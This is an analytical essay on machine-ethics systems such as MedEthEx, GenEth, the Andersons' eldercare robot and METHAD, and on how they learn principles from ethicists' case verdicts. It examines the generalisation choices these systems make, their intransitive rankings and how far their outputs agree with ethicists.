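The guesses also depend on each other. Suppose the ethicists had judged a fifth case, with some harm but no benefit at stake, and had said "accept". The third clause would then need a benefit minimum of 1 to exclude trying again in that case, so it would no longer apply to severe harm without benefit. The new verdict would also need its own clause. The most general one is (−4, −1, −1), which ignores harm and so makes accepting preferable even when the harm is severe. A single verdict about mild harm would therefore reverse the program's answer about severe harm, although a person could easily hold that the worker should accept when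 the harm is mild and try again when it is severe.

A better choice of cases would have avoided the problem. If the ethicists had judged, instead of case 3, the refusal with some harm and no benefit at stake, and had said "try again", dominance would have implied the verdict on case 3 and on every other refusal involving harm. Four verdicts would then have settled all 18 cases without guessing.

Guessing becomes riskier in other dilemmas that involve the same three duties, where combinations of differentials might occur that never arise with refusals. Anderson and colleagues planned to find out whether the same principle works there. The grid of possible differentials has 729 points, and the four clauses cover 440 of them, but dominance from the four taught verdicts justifies only 241. The 440 cannot all be right, because every point except the centre has a mirror image, obtained by swapping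 the actions, and at most one of the two can be positive, so no more than 364 points can be positive. For example, suppose one action does better than another by 1 on harm, but worse by 3 on benefit and by 1 on autonomy. Clause 3 makes the first action preferable, while clause 2 makes the second preferable.

### Could fixed weights do the same job?

MedEthEx learned clauses, although Dyoub and colleagues describe it as choosing the action with the greatest weighted sum of duties. No fixed weights could have produced its verdicts under the published coding of the cases. Cases 1 and 3 are enough to rule them out if the weight for autonomy is positive, and all four cases together rule out negative weights too.

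With *h*, *b* and *a* again as the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy, each taught verdict requires a positive weighted total:

- case 1: −4*h* − 4*b* + 3*a* > 0
- case 2: −2*b* + 2*a* > 0
- case 3: 2*h* + 2*b* − 2*a* > 0
- case 4: 4*b* − 2*a* > 0

Adding twice the first line, twice the second, four times the third and once the fourth must give a positive sum, because every part is positive. But the harm terms add up to −8 + 0 + 8 + 0 = 0, the benefit terms to −8 − 4 + 8 + 4 = 0, and the autonomy terms to 6 + 4 − 8 − 2 = 0. The sum is therefore zero whatever the weights are, which is a contradiction.

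The proof that duties can't have fixed weights depends on the numbers used to code the cases. The autonomy differentials of 3 and 2 make full autonomy count one and a half times as much as the lesser kind. In case 1, full autonomy outweighs severe harm and a significant benefit together. In case 3, half that amount of harm and benefit outweighs lesser autonomy. To match both verdicts, full autonomy would have to count more than twice as much as the lesser kind.

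Suppose accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 6 instead of 2, which raises its differential to 7. Weights of 2 for harm, 1 for benefit and 1.9 for autonomy then give MedEthEx's verdict in all 18 cases. Full autonomy contributes 7 × 1.9 = 13.3 towards accepting, while harm and benefit contribute at most 4 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 12 towards trying again, so the worker always accepts. Lesser autonomy contributes 2 × 1.9 = 3.8, which outweighs some benefit alone (2) but not some harm alone (4) or a significant benefit alone (4). Every remaining combination contributes more than 4 and so favours trying again.

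The designers chose equal steps for convenience. Nothing in the ethicists' verdicts shows that the step from lesser to full autonomy is the same size as the step from some harm to severe harm. The proof rules out only fixed weights on that particular scale, so it is compatible with the utilitarian view that all values can be added up.

Clauses still have a practical advantage over weights. A minimum only separates higher values from lower ones, so if the designers stretched the scale without changing the order of the values, the learning procedure would find new minimums and give the same 18 verdicts. With weights, the designers also have to get the distances between values right, and the ethicists said nothing about those distances.

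### Cautious and bold ways to generalise

MedEthEx generalises as far as its negative examples allow. The most cautious alternative is to use dominance alone, which would give 16 verdicts and leave the other two cases to the health worker. This fits the 2006 article, in which Anderson and colleagues say that an advisor can pass difficult decisions on to its user. It would be less suitable for a machine that acts on its own, because the machine would have to do something in the two open cases.

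Research on how people learn moral rules suggests a third policy, which is to lean towards narrow rules without requiring them. Children seldom hear which cases a rule doesn't cover, so they can't rely on negative examples to correct an overly broad rule. In *Rational Rules*, the philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that they learn through statistical inference, and in particular through the *size principle*. Under this principle, when several hypotheses fit all the examples, the one that covers the fewest possibilities becomes more probable with each further example.

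In *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, May (2023) illustrates the principle with dice. A friend has dice with between six and ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it 12 times, and every roll is below six. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but it would be a strange coincidence if the ten-sided one had. The chance of any particular sequence of 12 such rolls is (1/6)¹² with the six-sided die and (1/10)¹² with the ten-sided one, so the rolls are about 460 times as likely with the six-sided die.

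In general, if a hypothesis *h* covers size(*h*) possibilities and the learner sees *n* examples *D* drawn from whatever the true rule covers, the probability of the examples is

p(*D* | *h*) = (1 / size(*h*))ⁿ

Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior, p(*h*), which is how probable the hypothesis was before the examples, and divides by the total for all the hypotheses:

p(*h* | *D*) = p(*D* | *h*) p(*h*) / Σ p(*D* | *h′*) p(*h′*)

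Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, used the size principle to explain why many moral rules forbid doing something but not allowing it to happen. A child who hears about promise-breaking only when someone has broken a promise could infer the narrow rule "don't break promises" or the broad rule "keep promise-breaking to a minimum, whoever does it". A person's own broken promises are a small part of all broken promises, so the narrow rule is the smaller hypothesis, and the examples favour it.

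Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that a single example of someone intentionally causing an outcome was enough for participants to infer that the rule was about causing it. Under the size principle, one example is only weak evidence. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have already learned many rules, most of which forbid acts, and therefore expect a new rule to do so too. They call this an overhypothesis, a learned belief about what kinds of rules to expect. It plays the same role as the preference for general clauses in MedEthEx, except that people learn it from experience, while MedEthEx's designers built that preference in.

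Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested the size principle by varying the size of the narrow hypothesis. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35 per cent of each group wore a ribbon. A video then pointed out four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, as breaking a rule. Participants had to decide whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too. Depending on the condition, the group in the video made up 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the island. (In the last condition, participants met the other group only afterwards.)

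If the four rule-breakers all come from a group that makes up a fifth of the population, the rule probably applies only to that group, because otherwise some of them would likely have come from the other four fifths. If the group makes up 80 per cent of the population, the same pattern is much weaker evidence. People's answers moved in the direction that the size principle predicts, but they applied the rule to outsiders far more often than a learner with no initial preference between the two hypotheses would.

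| Size of the group in the video | Model with equal priors applies the rule to outsiders | Adults who did so |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% |

Partington and colleagues conclude that people start out favouring inclusive rules. Some such preference must exist, because the smallest hypothesis that fits the examples always has the highest likelihood. If every logically possible hypothesis began with equal probability, the most probable one after seeing the examples would cover only those examples, and nobody would generalise.

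But a fixed preference for inclusive rules doesn't explain the table, because it would give the same prior odds in all three conditions. If we read the percentages as probabilities, as in the comparison with the model, the prior odds in favour of an inclusive rule would have to be about 243 to 1 in the 20 per cent condition, 10 to 1 in the 50 per cent condition and a little over 2 to 1 in the 80 per cent condition. People seem to respond to group size much less strongly than the formula requires, perhaps because they don't treat four examples in one video as four independent pieces of evidence.

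A second experiment, with 120 children, found the same tendency towards inclusive rules. When the rule-breakers came from the 20 per cent group, children aged five and six applied the rule to outsiders 66 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for those aged seven and eight. The younger children's judgements didn't vary with group size, although the rules they stated in their own words did.

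People can also learn from being told that a choice is right or wrong, which is closer to MedEthEx's training. In *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'*, Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025) asked adults which of two groups of hostages to save. Each group appeared as the face of a die with small figures inside the spots, and both groups always contained the same number of people. The "correct" group was the one with more spots for some participants and fewer for others. Over 30 trials with feedback, participants learned these arbitrary rules well, and kept applying them in 20 further trials without feedback. In a second experiment, the groups in the later trials differed in size, and when the learned rule pointed to the smaller group, participants preferred to save more people. Their other moral beliefs could override the rule. MedEthEx has no such beliefs, so if its four verdicts had followed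 an arbitrary pattern, it would have applied that pattern to every later patient.

The size principle can also be applied to MedEthEx's two open cases. Suppose someone teaches a health worker when to try again by giving only cases 3 and 4 as examples, and the worker initially considers the three remaining verdict tables equally likely. The worker should try again in seven cases on the program's table, six on the middle one and five on the table that accepts both refusals. The probability of the two examples is therefore 1/49, 1/36 and 1/25 under the respective tables. After normalising, the tables have probabilities of about 23, 32 and 45 per cent. When some harm is at stake, the worker should then be 77 per cent confident in accepting the refusal, whereas MedEthEx's verdict is to try again. When the harm is severe, the worker should be 55 per cent confident in trying again, which is also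 MedEthEx's verdict.

This calculation assumes that the ethicists picked their examples from the cases in which trying again is right. If they instead picked four varied cases first and judged them afterwards, the size of each table is irrelevant and all three remain equally likely. Anderson and colleagues say only that they drew their four cases from the 18 possible ones. A fifth verdict, on the refusal with some harm and no benefit at stake, would narrow the choice of table more than either assumption about how the cases were picked. A verdict of "try again" would leave only the program's table, while "accept" would leave two, and one further question could decide between them.

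## How does the method cope with more features and more actions?

MedEthEx's designers took its duties from a textbook and fixed the scales before giving the program any cases. Other kinds of dilemma have no such textbook, and most machines have more than two options. GenEth, which Anderson and Anderson presented in 2014 and published in a journal version in 2018, starts with no features and builds the list from the cases an ethicist enters. They also claim that a learned principle can rank any number of actions. Building the list works fairly well, although the ethicist does the hard part. The ranking claim fails for the driving principle and for a later principle they published for a robot.

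### How contradictions produce features

Anderson and Anderson demonstrate GenEth on a machine that reminds patients to take their medication. If a patient refuses, the machine can notify an overseer or not.

| Case | Preferable action | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| The patient will come to harm without the dose | Notify | Harm |
| The dose would make the patient slightly more comfortable | Don't notify | Benefit and respect for autonomy |
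| The dose would make debilitating symptoms vanish | Notify | A finer scale for benefit |
| The dose would bring a small benefit, and the patient doesn't respond at all | Notify | Interaction |

In the first case, the ethicist enters harm as a feature of not notifying. GenEth infers a duty to maximise a feature if it is present in the preferable action or absent from the other one, and a duty to minimise it if it is absent from the preferable action or present in the other. Here the program proposes a duty to minimise harm, and the ethicist confirms it.

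GenEth then prompts for a case with the opposite verdict, and the ethicist enters the one about comfort. The preferable action now lacks the benefit, so the program proposes a duty to *minimise* benefit. The ethicist rejects this, which leaves a duty to maximise it. The preferable action is then worse on benefit and no better on anything else. GenEth doesn't allow this, so it prompts for a missing feature, and the ethicist adds respect for the patient's autonomy.

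The third case contradicts the second. In both, notifying is 2 better on benefit and 2 worse on autonomy, but the verdicts differ. The ethicist resolves this with a finer scale for benefit, extended from ±1 to ±2, so that a considerable benefit gives a differential of 4.

The resulting principle has three clauses, with the same minimums for harm and benefit as the second, third and fourth clauses of MedEthEx's principle. MedEthEx's first clause has no counterpart because it concerned fully autonomous refusals, and this dilemma has only one level of autonomy. GenEth therefore reproduced these minimums without being given the duties in advance.

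The patient who doesn't respond causes another contradiction with the second case, and this time the ethicist adds a new feature, interaction. This raises the number of possible combinations of differentials from 225 (5 × 9 × 5) to 1,125. The rule gains only one clause and one condition in an old clause, so it grows much more slowly than the list of combinations it replaces.

The program detects contradictions but can't identify their cause. A patient who says nothing hasn't clearly asked to be left alone, so the ethicist could have lowered the autonomy rating instead of adding interaction as a feature. The choice matters for an unresponsive patient whose missed dose would make no difference to his health. With the added feature, the machine should notify the overseer, but if silence only means that autonomy isn't at stake, there is no reason to notify.

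An ethicist can also remove any contradiction by adding a narrow enough feature, and GenEth doesn't limit the number of features. If every awkward case gets its own feature, the principle becomes another list of cases. It stays short only if the ethicist picks features that will also matter in other cases.

### Six driving cases

The driving principle has five clauses, and an action is preferable if it meets any one of them. Clause 1 requires only an advantage of at least 1 on staying in lane, clause 2 the same on preventing a collision, and clause 3 the same on preventing harm to people. Clause 4 requires an advantage of at least 1 on keeping to the speed limit and a loss of no more than 1 on preventing harm. Clause 5 requires a loss of no more than 1 on each of staying in lane, respecting autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm.

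The table gives the six cases behind this principle. The numbers are differentials in favour of the preferable action, and a positive number under "harm" means that this action prevents more harm.

| Case | Preferable action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm | Clauses met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
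| 2. The driver wanders out of the lane on an empty road | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3. The driver is speeding to a hospital with a passenger | Leave the driver alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4. The driver starts to brake for a bale of hay, with a vehicle close behind and no way to change lanes | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 and 3 |
| 5. The driver is far over the speed limit without an excuse | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
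| 6. The driver hasn't begun to brake for a person ahead and can't change lanes | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Anderson and Anderson match case 1 with the fourth clause and case 5 with the fifth, but as printed, the fourth clause covers case 5 and the fifth covers case 1.

The principle changed as cases were added. After case 1, an action was preferable if it was worse on autonomy by no more than 1. Case 2 required a separate clause for staying in lane. Case 3 introduced the speed limit and harm as features, but the existing clauses already gave the right verdict. Case 4 extended the scales for collisions and harm and led to a collision clause. The last two cases added clauses for harm and speed.

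Only four of the six verdicts are informative, because the other two can be inferred by dominance. In case 1, the actions differ only in autonomy, so leaving the driver alone is better on that duty and worse on none. The verdict in case 4 follows from the verdict in case 6, because taking control has at least as much in its favour on every duty as in case 6.

The collision clause has particularly weak support. Only case 4 meets it, and case 4 also meets the harm clause. Without the collision clause, the principle would still fit all six cases, but it would ignore collisions, because no other clause mentions them. GenEth added the collision clause before case 6 led to the harm clause. If the cases had come in a different order, GenEth might have produced a principle that gives no weight to wrecking the car as long as nobody gets hurt.

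Besides granting that six cases can't cover everything, Anderson and Anderson warn that the principle misses some interactions between the behaviours it does cover. The missing interactions turn out to be serious. Five duties form ten pairs. The cases set autonomy directly against staying in lane, the speed limit and harm. They set collisions against autonomy only when harm is also at stake, and the speed limit against harm only when autonomy is on the same side as harm. They never set the remaining five pairs against each other:

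- collisions and staying in lane
- collisions and the speed limit
- collisions and harm
- staying in lane and the speed limit
- staying in lane and harm

### Can the principle rank three actions?

A driver-assistance system with two options needs only one comparison, but a machine with many options needs a way to find the best one. The designers of MedEthEx deliberately left open whether ethical preference is transitive. In presenting GenEth, Anderson and Anderson claim that a principle can define a transitive relation that sorts actions into ranked groups. Actions in the same group are equally preferable, so the machine may choose any action from the top group.

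Ranked groups are possible only if ties carry over. If *a* ties with *b*, and *b* ties with *c*, all three belong in one group, so *a* must also tie with *c*. The driving principle doesn't meet this condition. Consider three actions that are the same for autonomy and the speed limit:

| Action | Collision | Lane | Harm | In plain English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | −1 | 0 | −2 | Stay in lane, with some collision damage and severe harm to a person |
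| *b* | 0 | −1 | −1 | Leave the lane, with some harm to a person |
| *c* | −1 | 0 | 0 | Stay in lane, with some collision damage and no harm to anyone |

Action *a* does better than *b* on staying in lane, and *b* does better on collisions and harm, so each is preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson treat such actions as equal, so *a* ties with *b*. Action *b* also ties with *c*, since *b* does better on collisions while *c* does better on staying in lane and harm. But *c* is preferable to *a* and not the other way round, because they differ only in that *a* causes severe harm. No set of ranked groups fits these three results.

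This could make a machine choose badly. Suppose it starts with the list *a*, *b*, *c* and swaps neighbours only when the first isn't preferable or equal to the second. It keeps *a* before *b* and *b* before *c*, so it selects *a*, the only one of the three that is worse than another. Whether someone suffers severe harm then depends on the starting order, which has no ethical significance.

The following counts measure how common ties are. They come from checking the published clauses, in both directions, against all 9 × 5 × 5 × 9 × 9 = 18,225 sets of differentials. The earlier count of 59,049 gave every feature the full range from −2 to 2. This one uses narrower scales for staying in lane and autonomy, because the six cases never rate either outside ±1.

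| | Sets of differentials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The principle makes exactly one action preferable | 5,230 | 29% |
| The principle makes each action preferable to the other | 12,995 | 71% |
| The principle makes neither action preferable | 0 | 0% |

Some of these sets will never occur on a road, so the percentages aren't forecasts of how often a car would be undecided. But some ties are serious conflicts, such as when one action is better by a single step on staying in lane and the other is better by the largest possible amount on harm. In another 158 ties, one action does at least as well as the other on every duty and better on at least one.

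Most ties come from the missing pairs. A clause gets an extra condition only when some reversed case would otherwise meet it. No action in the six reversed cases does better on staying in lane, preventing a collision or preventing harm, so the first three clauses each needed only one condition. If two actions each do better on a different one of these duties, both meet a clause and they tie.

A tie therefore doesn't show that the ethicists judged two actions equally good. They were never asked, for example, whether one step of lane-keeping matters as much as someone's life. Together with dominance, their six verdicts settle 3,608 of the 18,225 sets, or about 20 per cent. The machine can't distinguish the unsettled sets from real ties, and Anderson and Anderson's policy lets it choose either action.

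Anderson and Anderson noticed a small version of the problem in 2013. When there is only one duty and its minimum is −1, two identical actions each count as preferable to the other. They suggested treating equal actions as negative cases, which raises the minimum to 1. The driving principle doesn't include this remedy, since two identical actions still meet its fifth clause. The remedy wouldn't help with lane-keeping and harm anyway, because identical actions never meet the first three clauses.

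If we ignore ties, the driving principle's preferences never form a loop in which *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z* and *z* beats *x*, so any list of actions contains at least one that no other action beats. A machine could find such an action by comparing every pair instead of relying on a sorting routine. In the example, this would rule out *a* but leave a choice between *b* and *c* that nobody has judged.

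### Which cases would break the ties?

GenEth's guidance feature prompts the ethicist for combinations of duties that the principle doesn't yet cover, so its designers anticipated the need for more cases. The best ones to ask about are extreme, because dominance then extends the verdict to all the milder ones. Three questions would do most of the work:

- Should a car do 2 worse on staying in lane, the largest possible difference, to do 1 better on harm?
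- Should it do 4 worse on collisions, again the largest possible difference, to do 1 better on harm?
- Should it do 2 worse on staying in lane to do 1 better on collisions?

If the ethicists answer yes to all three, the clauses need extra conditions to exclude the reversed cases. One repair is to apply the lane clause only if the action does no worse on collisions and harm, apply the collision clause only if it does no worse on harm, and add both conditions to the fifth clause. The number of ties then falls from 12,995 to 2,707, or 15 per cent, and the three actions in the example rank *c* first, *b* second and *a* last. Nearly all the remaining ties involve the speed limit, so the next questions should be about speeding.

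The ethicists might not answer yes to every question. Many people would hesitate to wreck a car to spare someone a bruise, for example. If the ethicists sometimes answer no, the threshold lies somewhere between the extremes, and finding it takes more questions. A few well-chosen cases can still be far more useful than many similar ones. Four of the six original cases were similar in that something outweighed the driver's autonomy.

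### The robot that was built and the robot in the story

Anderson and Anderson report putting an ethical principle into a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and believe it was the first robot to choose its actions by such a principle. The prototype reminded people to take their medication. An overseer entered the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could cause and how many hours it would take for that harm to occur. The overseer also entered the greatest benefit of the dose and how many hours it would take for the patient to lose that benefit. From these inputs, the program calculated how the duty levels of each action changed over time.

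The same paper and an earlier one by Anderson and Anderson, *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, describe a much more capable robot called EthEl, which works in an assisted living facility. EthEl leaves its charger to visit residents, fetches a nurse for someone in distress, and lets a resident postpone a dose that would only make him more comfortable. Later, when the resident will soon be in pain without the dose, EthEl reminds him again and then tells a nurse. It sorts its possible actions again after every new task or change in circumstances. Anderson and Anderson wrote this scenario to show what such a robot might do, and it isn't evidence that any robot has done it.

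Later work moved part of the way towards the scenario. Dennis and Fisher report that the Andersons and Vincent Berenz connected the system to a simulator for Nao robots (*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, 2018), and *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) covers virtual and physical versions of the robot. The robot has six actions: charge its battery, remind the patient about medication, engage a patient who hasn't moved for some time, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or look for a task.

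To choose an action, the robot reduces what it senses to ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "low battery", "reminded" and "refused medication". A decision tree (a branching series of tests) converts these perceptions into levels for seven duties. The designers derived the tree from examples that the project's ethicist supplied. A principle with ten clauses then ranks the actions, and the robot carries out the top one.

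*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) gives the duty levels for when the robot should remind the patient. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) gives them for later, when the patient has refused and the battery is full. The numbers below are the levels for honouring commitments, staying ready for work, preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, in that order. The other two duties are at 0 in both situations.

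| Action | When a reminder is due | After the patient refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1, 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0, 1, −1, −1, 0 |
| Remind | **1, −1, 0, −1, 0** | −1, −1, −1, −1, 0 |
| Engage | −1, −1, 0, −1, 0 | 0, −1, −1, −1, 0 |
| Warn | −1, 0, 0, −1, −1 | **0, 0, 1, −1, −1** |
| Notify | −1, 0, 0, −1, −2 | 0, 0, 1, −1, −2 |
| Look for a task | −1, −1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, −1, −1, 1, 0 |

At first, reminding ranks highest because it is the only action that honours the robot's commitment. After the refusal, the same principle gives a different result because the degree to which each action satisfies or violates the duties has changed. Repeating the reminder no longer satisfies any duty, while warning the patient and notifying the overseer would both help to prevent harm. The robot warns the patient because notifying the overseer would violate the patient's autonomy more.

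The decision tree therefore contributes as much to the choice as the principle does. If the ethicist had rated warning and notifying the same on autonomy, the two actions would have tied and the robot could have gone straight to the overseer. Dennis and Fisher note that published systems of this kind either use very simple methods to turn evidence into ethical features or get the answers from outside the system. They also point out that a robot can measure its readiness largely by its battery charge but has no comparable way to measure "good".

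Ten yes-or-no perceptions allow at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations, some of them impossible, such as a battery that is both low and fully charged. The designers could have stored the best action for each situation in a table. A principle makes it easier to add an action, because they only have to work out the new action's duty levels. It should also make the choice easier to explain, but Liao and colleagues admit that the robot couldn't yet explain its choices, because much of the relevant knowledge was still implicit in the system. They propose representing the choice as a set of arguments that attack each other. In the refusal example, the argument for warning defeats the argument for looking for a task, and the robot could cite the clause responsible: warning does better on preventing harm and isn't too much worse on doing good.

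### Does later work fix the ranking?

Liao and colleagues treat ties more carefully than the GenEth paper does. They read each clause as showing that an action is "preferable (or equal)" to another. They conclude that the principle gives no ethical justification for choosing between two actions if each meets a clause against the other. They also allow for several orderings of the same actions and count any action that comes first in one of them as a solution. The refusal example has only one ordering, so warning is the only solution.

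But they don't show that the eldercare principle always produces a sensible ordering, and it doesn't. If everything else is equal, readiness levels of 1 and 0 tie, and so do 0 and −1, but 1 beats −1. The principle can also produce a worse result than inconsistent ties. Suppose three actions differ only in how ready they leave the robot and how much good they do. The labels are only illustrations.

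| Action | Readiness | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | 2 | −1 |
| Help a resident | −2 | 1 |
| Stand by | 0 | 0 |

Charging beats helping, because one clause lets an advantage of at least 3 in readiness outweigh a loss of up to 2 in good. Helping beats standing by, because another clause lets an advantage of at least 1 in good outweigh a loss of up to 3 in readiness. Standing by beats charging for the same reason. None of these preferences holds in the other direction, so the three actions form a loop and each is worse than one of the others.

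Comparing every pair no longer helps, because no action is unbeaten. If an ordering only requires each action to be preferable or equal to the next, as in Liao and colleagues' example, any of the three actions can come first and all three are solutions. The loop may never occur in practice. No group of three actions in the published tables has these levels, and the decision tree may never produce them together. But the principle doesn't rule the loop out. Its correct verdicts in every training case don't rule it out either, because each case compared only two actions and so could not contain a loop of three.

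The designers could check for loops before using a principle, since the number of possible duty levels is finite. If they found one, they would have to decide which of the three preferences to give up. Asking ethicists to rank three or more actions in a single case would provide evidence for that decision that comparing pairs alone can't.

### Time and probability

None of the clauses includes time or probability, although both matter to a robot deciding whether to let a patient skip a dose. Anderson and Anderson call them meta-features because they affect the values of the ethically relevant features without being such features themselves. On this view, time determines how much harm is at stake at a given moment, and probability determines how likely that value is to be correct. Both belong in the part of the system that supplies the feature values, and the principle only compares those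 values.

This works well for the medication example. Suppose missing a dose does no harm at first but causes some harm after two hours. If the patient refuses at the start and the dose has only a small benefit, the robot respects the patient's autonomy and doesn't notify anyone. After two hours, notifying someone better prevents harm, so a different clause of the rule applies. The same rule covers both cases, so nobody has to write a separate one for every hour.

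Probability is harder to handle this way. A small chance of death and a certain mild headache might both be given the same value for harm, and the principle would then have to treat them alike, even if ethicists wouldn't. JEREMY, the Andersons' utilitarian program, multiplied each outcome by its likelihood. A robot that did the same would treat a 50 per cent chance of severe harm (2 × 0.5) as equal to certain mild harm (1 × 1). Multiplying in this way builds in a substantive ethical assumption about risk before the principle is applied, so no case judgement about the resulting numbers could correct it. If ethicists gave different verdicts on the two risks, GenEth would at least report a contradiction, and they could then add risk as a feature like any other.

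Anderson and Anderson allow that probability could also be used to give a clause a degree of certainty, based on how large a majority of ethicists supported the cases behind it. A machine could then tell a clause with unanimous support from one with a narrow majority, though this wouldn't help with conflicts that no ethicist has judged.

Time can also matter in a way that a feature's current value doesn't capture. Anderson and Anderson point out that one action may be possible later while another is possible only now. If one resident wants a book from a high shelf and another needs help before leaving for an appointment, the robot can do both by helping the second resident first. Comparing the actions by how much good each does now would miss that. Anderson and Anderson suggest including future actions among the options, but the robot would then be choosing between sequences of actions, and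 the number of possible sequences grows very quickly.

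## Do the learned principles match ethicists' judgements, and does a match show that they are right?

A learned principle reproduces the verdicts in its training cases by design, so matching them is weak evidence that anyone else would accept the principle. Anderson and Anderson therefore compared the principles that GenEth had learned with the answers of five ethicists. They call the comparison an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by whether its conversation can pass for a person's. In their version, an ethicist and the program each choose an action in the same dilemmas, and nobody has to guess who is answering. The program passes if "a significant number" of its answers match the ethicist's, but Anderson and Anderson don't say how many that is.

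The test had 28 multiple-choice questions in four domains: reminding patients about medication, asking patients to reconsider a refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. One of the five ethicists worked on the project. Of the 140 answers, 123 (about 88 per cent) matched the program's.

| Ethicist | Answers that differed from the program's | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own ethicist | 0 of 28 | 100% |
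| Outside ethicist A | 3 of 28 | 89% |
| Outside ethicist B | 3 of 28 | 89% |
| Outside ethicist C | 4 of 28 | 86% |
| Outside ethicist D | 7 of 28 | 75% |

All five ethicists agreed with the program on 17 questions, and a majority agreed with it on the other 11. Anderson and Anderson conclude that the ethicists reached a consensus on all 28 dilemmas.

### What the outside ethicists thought

The project's ethicist helped produce the verdicts, so agreement from that ethicist isn't an independent check. The other four ethicists matched the program on 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent. Leaving out the project's ethicist therefore lowers the published figure only slightly, but it weakens the claim about majorities more.

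The 17 answers that differed from the program's were spread over 11 questions, with at most two on any question, so five questions had one dissenter and six had two. The project's ethicist never dissented, so on those six questions the outside ethicists split two against two.

| Number of questions | Outside ethicists who agreed with the program |
|---|---|
| 17 | 4 of 4 |
| 5 | 3 of 4 |
| 6 | 2 of 4 |

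So on more than a fifth of the questions, the program had a majority only because the project's ethicist voted for it. Three votes to two would be a weak consensus whoever cast them, and the Andersons' policy is that machines shouldn't make decisions where ethicists have no consensus.

The program matched the outside ethicists as often as any set of answers could have, because it never gave an answer that only a minority of them chose. Two outside ethicists picked at random gave the same answer only about 77 per cent of the time, so on average they agreed with the program more than with each other. The 15 per cent of their answers that differed from the program's came entirely from disagreement among the ethicists, which a better learning method couldn't have reduced. But the opposite answers to the six questions on which the ethicists split evenly would have matched just as often.

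Anderson and Anderson expect the result to improve if they reword the questions to make the relevant ethical features clearer. That would help if some ethicists had misread a case. But a question that mentions only the features in the principle discourages ethicists from considering anything else. The score could then rise because ethicists overlooked something the principle leaves out, and the designers would miss objections they need to hear.

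The refusal of treatment was the most contested domain. Anderson and Anderson point out that it is ethically sensitive and that a machine is less likely to work there on its own. For this dilemma, they also had the most help from the medical ethics literature.

### Old cases and new ones

Seventeen of the 28 questions were training cases and only 11 were held-out cases, which GenEth hadn't learned from. An outside ethicist who agrees with GenEth on a training case is endorsing a verdict that people gave the program. This agreement is worth checking because the method assumes that ethicists agree on those verdicts, but only the held-out cases can show whether the principle extends correctly to new cases.

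Neither the 2014 report nor Anderson and Anderson's 2015 article states the agreement on held-out cases separately. The outside ethicists gave 44 answers on these cases, and the published totals are consistent with anywhere from 27 matches (61 per cent) to all 44.

Anderson and Anderson print the two held-out driving questions. In one, the driver is alone, sees a bale of hay ahead and starts to brake. If braking is as good as anything the car could do, taking control and leaving the driver alone differ only in respect for the driver's autonomy. The same is true of the training case in which the driver moves into a clear lane. The question would then have new wording but the same duty differentials as a case GenEth had already learned, so the principle could hardly give the wrong answer.

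In the other question, the driver is mildly over the speed limit. The 2014 report doesn't give the program's answer, but one can work out what the five-clause driving principle implies under different codings.

| How much better taking control does on the speed limit | What the principle makes preferable |
|---|---|
| 2 | Taking control |
| 1 | Each action to the other (a tie) |
| 0 | Leaving the driver alone |

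In the training case about the drive to hospital, speeding is rated −1 and slowing down 1, a difference of 2. If mild speeding gets the same rating, then under the learned principle the car should take over from someone who is slightly over the limit, which many people would find intrusive. To get the opposite answer, the designers would have to treat mild speeding as no violation. The ethicists read a sentence, but the principle takes numbers as input, so a match on this question would depend as much on the choice of numbers as on what GenEth had learned.

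### METHAD

A clinical ethics program from the Technical University of Munich shows more clearly how much difference held-out cases make. The program, which Meier, Hein and colleagues describe in *METHAD*, advises for or against a medical intervention. Like MedEthEx, it is based on Beauchamp and Childress's principles, and its questions cover benefit, harm and autonomy. It uses a fuzzy cognitive map rather than a learned rule with clauses. The map is a network in which each point stands for a fact or an ethical concept, and each link has a weight for how strongly one point influences another.

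For example, whether the patient is capable of making the decision affects the point for autonomy, which affects a point for following the patient's wishes. At each step, the program updates every point by adding up the weighted values of the points that feed into it, then using an S-shaped function to squeeze the total into the range 0 to 1. It repeats this until the values settle, then reads off a recommendation between 0 (strongly against the intervention) and 1 (strongly in favour). A value of 0.5 or more counts as approval.

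The recommendation can change while METHAD runs, depending on the order in which influences arrive. When a competent patient refuses a life-saving treatment, the value first jumps because the treatment would do so much good. It falls once the effect of the patient's full capacity to decide has passed through the network, and METHAD's final recommendation is against treatment. MedEthEx's designers trained it to give the same answer for the antibiotic refusal.

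METHAD learns its weights with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random sets of weights and finds those whose recommendations come closest to the ethicists' solutions. It combines these into a new generation, occasionally adds random changes, and repeats the process until performance reaches a target or stops improving.

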